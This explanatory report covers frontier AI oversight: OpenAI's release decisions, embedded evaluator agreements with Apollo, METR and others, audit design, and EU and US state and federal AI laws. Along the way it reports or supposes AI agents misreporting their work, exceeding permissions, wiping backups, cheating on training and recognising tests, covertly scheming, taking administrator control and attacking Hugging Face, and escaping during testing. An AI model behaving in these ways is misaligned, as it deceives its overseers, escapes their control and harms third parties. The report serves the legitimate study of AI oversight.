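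OpenAI deserves some credit for both decisions. Rating Astra Critical brought delays and restrictions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid that finding, which makes it more believable than a reassuring one would have been. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a planned launch. But Sam Altman described that decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work and acts without permission is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. The decision would be harder for a model that customers badly want and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

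Astra is closer to that case, and the weak point is the standard for release. OpenAI's framework describes a Critical model in terms that experts can test, but it sets no figure for when the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If Astra had refused 80% of the jailbreaks instead of 91.5%, or attacked the security systems in two honeypot tests out of 300, an outsider couldn't tell from the framework whether OpenAI would have had to hold it back. This makes it hard to show that OpenAI has broken its own rule. The problem matters even if the people weighing the evidence are honest, because a company with a launch date has a reason to find the evidence good enough.

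David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in the Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, while OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices. This is one former employee's view, but few people have seen more closely how the company prepares its evidence.

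A developer could make its judgement easier to check by publishing the results that would block a release before the tests begin. For the payroll agent, these might be an upper bound above one violation per million jobs, a monitor that misses more than 1% of planted violations, or signs that the agent recognises more than a tenth of its tests. The company would still set its own standard, but could no longer adjust it after seeing the results.

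OpenAI has since suggested that the industry set such limits together. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards at each agreed threshold before building anything more capable. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where that threshold lies or what a developer would have to do to pass.

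## Can outsiders check a developer's safety claims?

Publishing a limit in advance stops a developer from moving it, but the developer still runs the tests and reports the results. The company in the payroll example might put its agent through ten batches of ten jobs and publish only the best batch. An agent that fails one job in ten has a 35% chance of completing a batch without a failure, so the company would have a 99% chance of getting at least one perfect batch. An outsider would have to see the other nine batches to catch this.

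### What each kind of check can find

Most outside checks so far have tested finished or nearly finished models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups assessed abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and whether the model deceived people or undermined oversight. The testers use their own methods, so they may find problems the company didn't think to look for.

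Such testers might have caught the payroll agent wiping backups. If it did so in 2% of the relevant kind of run, about 150 of those runs would give them a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But they could not have learned from testing the agent alone that the company had already seen the problem and filed the result away.

Outsiders also can't see how a model developed its behaviour during training. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests of the final model won't be enough to detect "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It wants third parties to carry out training-run assessments, which examine intermediate versions of the model, the tasks it was trained on, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. At OpenAI, an assessor with those records might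 have noticed that training was rewarding models for cheating. Someone testing only the finished model might see it cheat, but could miss this if the model recognised the test.

An audit of the company examines the organisation as well as the model. Auditors might ask who can copy the weights, who may stop a training run, and whether staff follow the safety policy when a launch is near. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its models, records and staff, and can follow up on surprising answers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the alignment of the developer's models, its monitoring of its own agents, and the security controls and permissions that limit those agents. It also recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

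According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many researchers, including some at Apollo, think the attack on Hugging Face might not have happened if outside observers had been permanently stationed at OpenAI. That is possible, but OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' message board two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. An observer would have had to judge the same evidence better than they did, then persuade someone with the power to stop the test.

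### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making outside checks routine. Auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. A developer can pass one of these checks and fail the other. If the payroll company says it tests its agent once a year, and does, its claim is true, but it could still fail a sensible standard that required a test after every update.

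The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine the company's hardware, its decision-making and the AI systems it uses only internally. The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
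| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | A baseline for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
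| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and how the company allocates its computing power. Computing power illustrates why deception is hard to rule out. Suppose a developer's data centres can supply 100 million chip-hours a month, and its records account for 97 million. The remaining 3 million could be idle time, or about 4,100 chips could have spent the whole month on an undisclosed training run. The auditor would have to find out which without relying on the company's word.

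Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For example, an audit of GPT-6 Astra's conduct would have been a poor guide to GPT-6.1 Astra's. They therefore recommend continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and periodic reviews of what changes more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

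The paper's contributors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, which could all gain work from the proposal, although not every contributor endorses all of it. These organizations' interest is a good reason for somebody else to decide who qualifies as an auditor, but it doesn't make the case for audits wrong.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. "Employee-level access" is ambiguous, since a new engineer and the head of safety can open very different files.

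A more precise version followed on 18 September in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
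- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can request redactions only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests, such as privacy and security.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
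- They have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Apollo Research's own standard is access equal to an employee's, including any data and logs that a developer might prefer to hide, and it excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR also wanted evaluators to be able to run their own experiments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar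 questions would typically have".

Anthropic announced an arrangement close to this the next day. It gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

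Anthropic gives outside reviewers one of three tiers of access, and METR is alone in the top one. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

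According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared giving METR employee-level access to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for the daily work, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

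Other developers have mostly supported embedded evaluators in principle. The Forum's letter links to posts calling for them by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced an arrangement like Anthropic's. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed several companies without waiting for a release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

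### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the groups could not independently reveal any redactions.

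On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and METR had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire makes tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Apollo explained its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce explained its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) compares all four.

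| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; then a second assessment, of its monitoring | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Access | Relevant training code, data, records and intermediate versions, for agreed models and periods | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
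| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Under OpenAI's general protocol | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Under OpenAI's general protocol |
| Control over publication | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | Under OpenAI's general protocol | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
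| Duration | Four months | No length announced | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | No length announced |

One important improvement on the summer pilot is that Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public when a redaction has affected their conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will also report which requests for more access OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

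But Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who is worried about a colleague's decision would probably hesitate to contact Apollo under that rule.

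Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer on the approved list might say her manager ignored an alert. If no record of the alert survives and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that an engineer had reported an ignored alert. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but interviewing employees privately and then giving OpenAI a right of reply would do that too.

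The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another such model, it would have to leave them out of its public report. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disagreements there. The committee can therefore act as a forum in Bovens's sense, but it can't do much for outsiders who don't know there is anything to ask about.

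Goodfire's work looks the least like an outside check. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer. METR has more freedom because it will set its own priorities within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

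OpenAI replies that no standard yet exists for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company is right about the standard, and a first attempt inside a business full of trade secrets will have gaps. OpenAI can reasonably call the November agreements a first step, but they don't fulfil Altman's promise of "employee-like access". The Forum had explained what that should mean two months earlier, and Anthropic had given METR something close to it in October.

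Apollo, one of the assessors, soon joined the disagreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models can covertly work against people, however well it does its job. The public knows about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its constraints.

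### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an auditor with full access may hesitate to offend the company that hired it. The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required many polluting plants to get environmental audits from private firms that the plants themselves chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

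In an experiment with 473 plants, about half were randomly assigned to a new auditing system for two years. These plants no longer chose their auditors but were assigned them at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated some of their measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. In response, plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from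 the random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements.

A hypothetical AI example shows why the combination might work. An auditing firm earns 10 million dollars a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. It finds a serious fault, and reporting it would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, which would cost the firm 20 million dollars in expected income. If a second team rechecks one audit in ten, the penalty for hiding the fault has to exceed 200 million dollars to outweigh that loss. But if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor and pays it the same fee whatever it finds, reporting the fault costs the firm nothing, and even a small penalty is enough.

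Refusing the developer's money, as Transluce has, removes only part of this pressure. Research groups also value access, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce gets in 2027. But groups such as METR and Apollo exist because their staff worry about dangerous AI, and a reputation for leniency would hurt them. Gujarat's auditors had much less reason to care whether anyone believed their reports, so AI evaluators would probably not become as lenient under the same arrangement.

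The remedy is also harder to copy for AI. Engineers in Gujarat could return to a chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. Two honest AI evaluators might disagree about whether a model had schemed, so a repeat check would expose invented results more easily than poor judgement. Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable. Sending biosecurity specialists to examine a monitoring system would keep them independent but waste their expertise. In a workable version, an outside body would choose evaluators from the qualified groups, pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

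Brundage and colleagues propose several weaker safeguards that wouldn't need such a body. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

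### Who would audit the auditors?

Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body, which could take over the choice of auditor. To be useful, it would need the power to send in an assessor whom a developer didn't want. If it only wrote standards, each developer could still hire whichever assessor interpreted them most generously. If the largest developers also appointed its board and funded it, the problem found in Gujarat would recur, because they would control the body meant to oversee their audits.

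Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Its authority would therefore not come from the developers, but it could do little about a shortage of qualified auditors.

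The shortage is already severe. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Apollo's six people have a little over 4,000 working hours in four months. To have a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 10,000, they would need to read about 30,000 transcripts chosen at random. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, and the longest would take far more time.

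Assessors can search for suspicious transcripts instead of reading at random, or have AI systems do the reading, though the AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation made serious mistakes. Training more assessors takes time, and the people who already have the skills often work for the developers, so the waiting periods that protect independence make the shortage of assessors worse, at least at first.

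A superficial audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. For years the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The certificate reassured surgeons and patients while the company secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections it knew were coming. The company went into liquidation in 2010, so women with faulty implants sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that the certifier had been negligent. The certificate did not excuse the company's founder, whom French courts had already convicted of fraud.

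An AI developer could use a certificate in the same way without lying. Suppose auditors confirm that the payroll agent never exceeds its permissions, and the company's sales staff tell customers that independent experts have found it safe. If the agent then deletes backups that it had permission to delete, the company can blame the auditors, who can answer that they agreed to check only whether it stayed within its permissions. The auditors deserve blame if they tested carelessly, or if they knew how the sales staff were using their report and kept quiet. But the company is still responsible, because it chose what the auditors would check, knew about the backups and decided to sell the agent.

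## What does the law require before release?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to hire an independent auditor for its frontier models. Without such a requirement, auditors work at the developer's invitation and can lose access whenever the developer withdraws it. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the laws now in force mostly require disclosure. Of the authorities that enforce these laws, only the European Commission can make a company take a model off the market.

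### The laws already in force

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that line, which can be before training ends. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. (Article 14, on human oversight, belongs to separate rules for high-risk systems.)

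A provider doesn't need permission to launch a model. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are weakest before release, because the Act exempts research and testing until a model goes on the market. That exemption would probably cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

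California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. Most duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over 1 billion dollars of damage.

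When a large developer launches a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the release. It can therefore comply by publishing the summary at launch, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. For models it uses internally, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

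SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General. Such reports may reveal problems that a published summary leaves out. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to the bill removed contractors from this protection, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

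### The laws that take effect later

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought it too vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the later amendments, which align the act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. In the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, the legislature declares that it wants more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

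As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would also have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped this requirement. Unlike California, New York has an office funded by developers and a financial regulator with the power to add reporting requirements. These could matter more than the penalties, which BillTrack50 (2026) puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

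Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require an independent third party to audit developers' compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

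California has passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. A designated organization may accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

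From 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered auditors from conducting audits for compliance with state law. The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the legislature weakened the bill's rules on auditor independence. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company they audited. The final version only stops them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit.

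| Law | Who must comply | Duty before release | Internal use | Who checks | Sanction | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks | Largely exempt until a model is on the market | European Commission | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
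| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish a safety framework, and a report by the time of launch | In the framework, plus confidential summaries | State officials; no auditor | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Much the same as California | Covered, on California's model | An office in the Department of Financial Services; no auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
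| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish a safety framework and a report | In the framework, plus regular summaries | State officials and a yearly independent audit | Civil penalties, larger for repeat violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | None for developers | No duty | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
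| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | None for developers | No duty | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General | 1 January 2029 |

Even the Illinois audit isn't a condition of release. It happens once a year, and OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready within weeks, so a developer could launch several models between audits.

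The fines also differ enough to affect what companies do. In the earlier example, a developer was 75 million dollars better off if it skipped a safety test. If its published framework had promised that test, California could fine it up to 1 million dollars, which would barely reduce the gain. If the company had a worldwide turnover of 20 billion dollars and skipping the test broke European law, the fine could reach 600 million. It would then have a financial reason to run the test if it saw more than a one-in-eight chance of paying that much.

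### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would add audits and a power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four other House members. It uses California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and divides developers by how much they earned and spent on AI over the previous three years.

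| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer must pass both financial tests to count as large or very large. A laboratory that spent 10 billion dollars on a powerful model and kept it for its own use might have no revenue, and would then be exempt from the audits.

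The licensed verifier has a harder job than the auditor, because it must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would cover internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the response was adequate.

The developer would still pick its verifier, which was part of the problem in Gujarat. But the verifier would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would receive each report at the same time as the developer. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. However, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so they could not bring the kind of negligence claim that TÜV Rheinland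 lost in Paris.

The bill gives verifiers a weak standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The system in the worked example had a 0.10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. If it brings benefits worth $10 billion a year, it passes easily without the extra test, even though that test would save society five times its cost. Under a better standard, verifiers would also consider whether the developer could cheaply reduce the risk further.

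Frontier developers of every size would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The fine for breaking the reporting rules could reach 1 million dollars a day. Even at that rate, a violation would have to last 75 days before the fine matched what the developer in the example gained by skipping its test.

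The strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. After that, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it based on new findings. Violations could cost 10 million dollars a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

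This is an emergency power, so a developer wouldn't need approval for an ordinary launch. It would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but it could slow down an official who has good reason to act and can't yet meet the bill's conditions.

### State laws and the next Congress

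In return for these federal duties, the bill would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk rules on frontier developers for disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how companies use AI. The sponsors say in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that they want a single national standard instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

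California might have to stop enforcing SB 53's framework rules months before anything replaced them. The bill's ban on state rules has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and get their first audit. A very large developer would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client, and the bill sets no date for that licensing.

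*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

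The original bill is unlikely to become law as written. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the bill was referred to committee on 23 July, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Trahan's party, the Democrats, will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a stricter bill more likely to get a vote, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate. If President Trump vetoed the stricter bill and every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override the veto.

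### A promise made at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

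Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal penalty. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the President's anger. The promise could become indirectly enforceable if a large developer wrote the external auditor into its published framework. California could then fine the developer for not following that framework if it never hired an auditor, so a cautious company might leave the auditor out.

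### Objections to the new rules

SB 53 has the same weakness more generally. It punishes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a framework that promises little carries the least legal risk. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a framework full of vague words like "appropriate". The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by allowing officials to set minimum requirements.

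Cost is a more familiar complaint. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it 5 to 10 million dollars a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Companies would pay for their own audits. A company that barely counts as large under the FRONTIER Act might earn only 17 million dollars a year, but it would spend at least 333 million a year on AI. If an audit cost 10 million, it would add about 3% to that budget. The companies the bill targets can afford this, but that is a poor reason to require the same audit of a small start-up.

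California allows developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but a company can satisfy these laws by reporting to all three states within 72 hours. Levi and colleagues worry about a patchwork of state laws, an objection that would be much stronger if one state prohibited what another required. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. For now, the main burden is repeated paperwork. Legislators could reduce it by accepting a single report, and states could still demand more.

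Another criticism is that Illinois is requiring audits before anyone has agreed on how to do them. This matters less when the auditor only checks compliance. If the payroll company's framework commits it to testing its agent after every update, an auditor can compare the dates of the updates and the tests. Judging whether those tests could detect a scheming model is much harder, and few people are qualified to try. Illinois left 18 months between signing the law and requiring audits, but the California criteria that might help are not due until the day the audit requirement takes effect, so the first audits will probably be uneven.

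Thresholds based on computing power have a deeper problem, which is that a model doesn't abruptly become more dangerous when its training crosses one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token the model learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which puts it above the European threshold and below the American ones. Supporters can reply that a company knows its computing budget before training starts but can't measure dangerous abilities until there is a model to test.

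That reply works only if officials can adjust the number. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and a fixed threshold would miss it. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so more efficient models could fall below it unless Congress changed the law.

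### An agent that escapes during testing

Suppose the payroll company has become a large frontier developer. While the company is testing an unreleased agent's hacking skills, the agent escapes and wipes a stranger's server. This causes $200,000 of damage but injures nobody.

The company probably has no duty to report the escape under the EU's AI Act, because the model isn't on the market. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The damage is also far below the law's threshold of 1 billion dollars. The company would have to report the escape if the agent had deceived it to evade monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but this was a test of hacking. If the agent simply found an open connection, the state might learn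 of the escape only from a quarterly summary, and only if the company had assessed the risk.

The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois will help only if the escape counts as an incident. Both states modelled their laws on California's, so the company could raise the same argument about injuries. The FRONTIER Act avoids that argument by counting any loss of control as an incident. But the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment only from a very large developer, which this company isn't. The Secretary could stop the tests only on the ground that they threatened a catastrophe, and one wiped server would probably not be enough to show that.

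In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff discovered on 4 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 7 July, four days before the attack, if this counted as a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define. California's 15-day limit would have run until 19 July, after the attack. Four days might have been enough for an official to ask why agents were still using the service, though outside investigators later needed six days at OpenAI to study what the agents had done. OpenAI also resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and none of these laws, nor the federal bill, would have required it to get permission first.

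## Can courts hold a developer to account for choices made before release?

A California court may decide whether OpenAI ran those tests lawfully. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Most other lawsuits about AI concern a product that somebody used, but most of the agents in this attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The case is therefore hard to fit into negligence or product liability, the claims that injured people usually bring.

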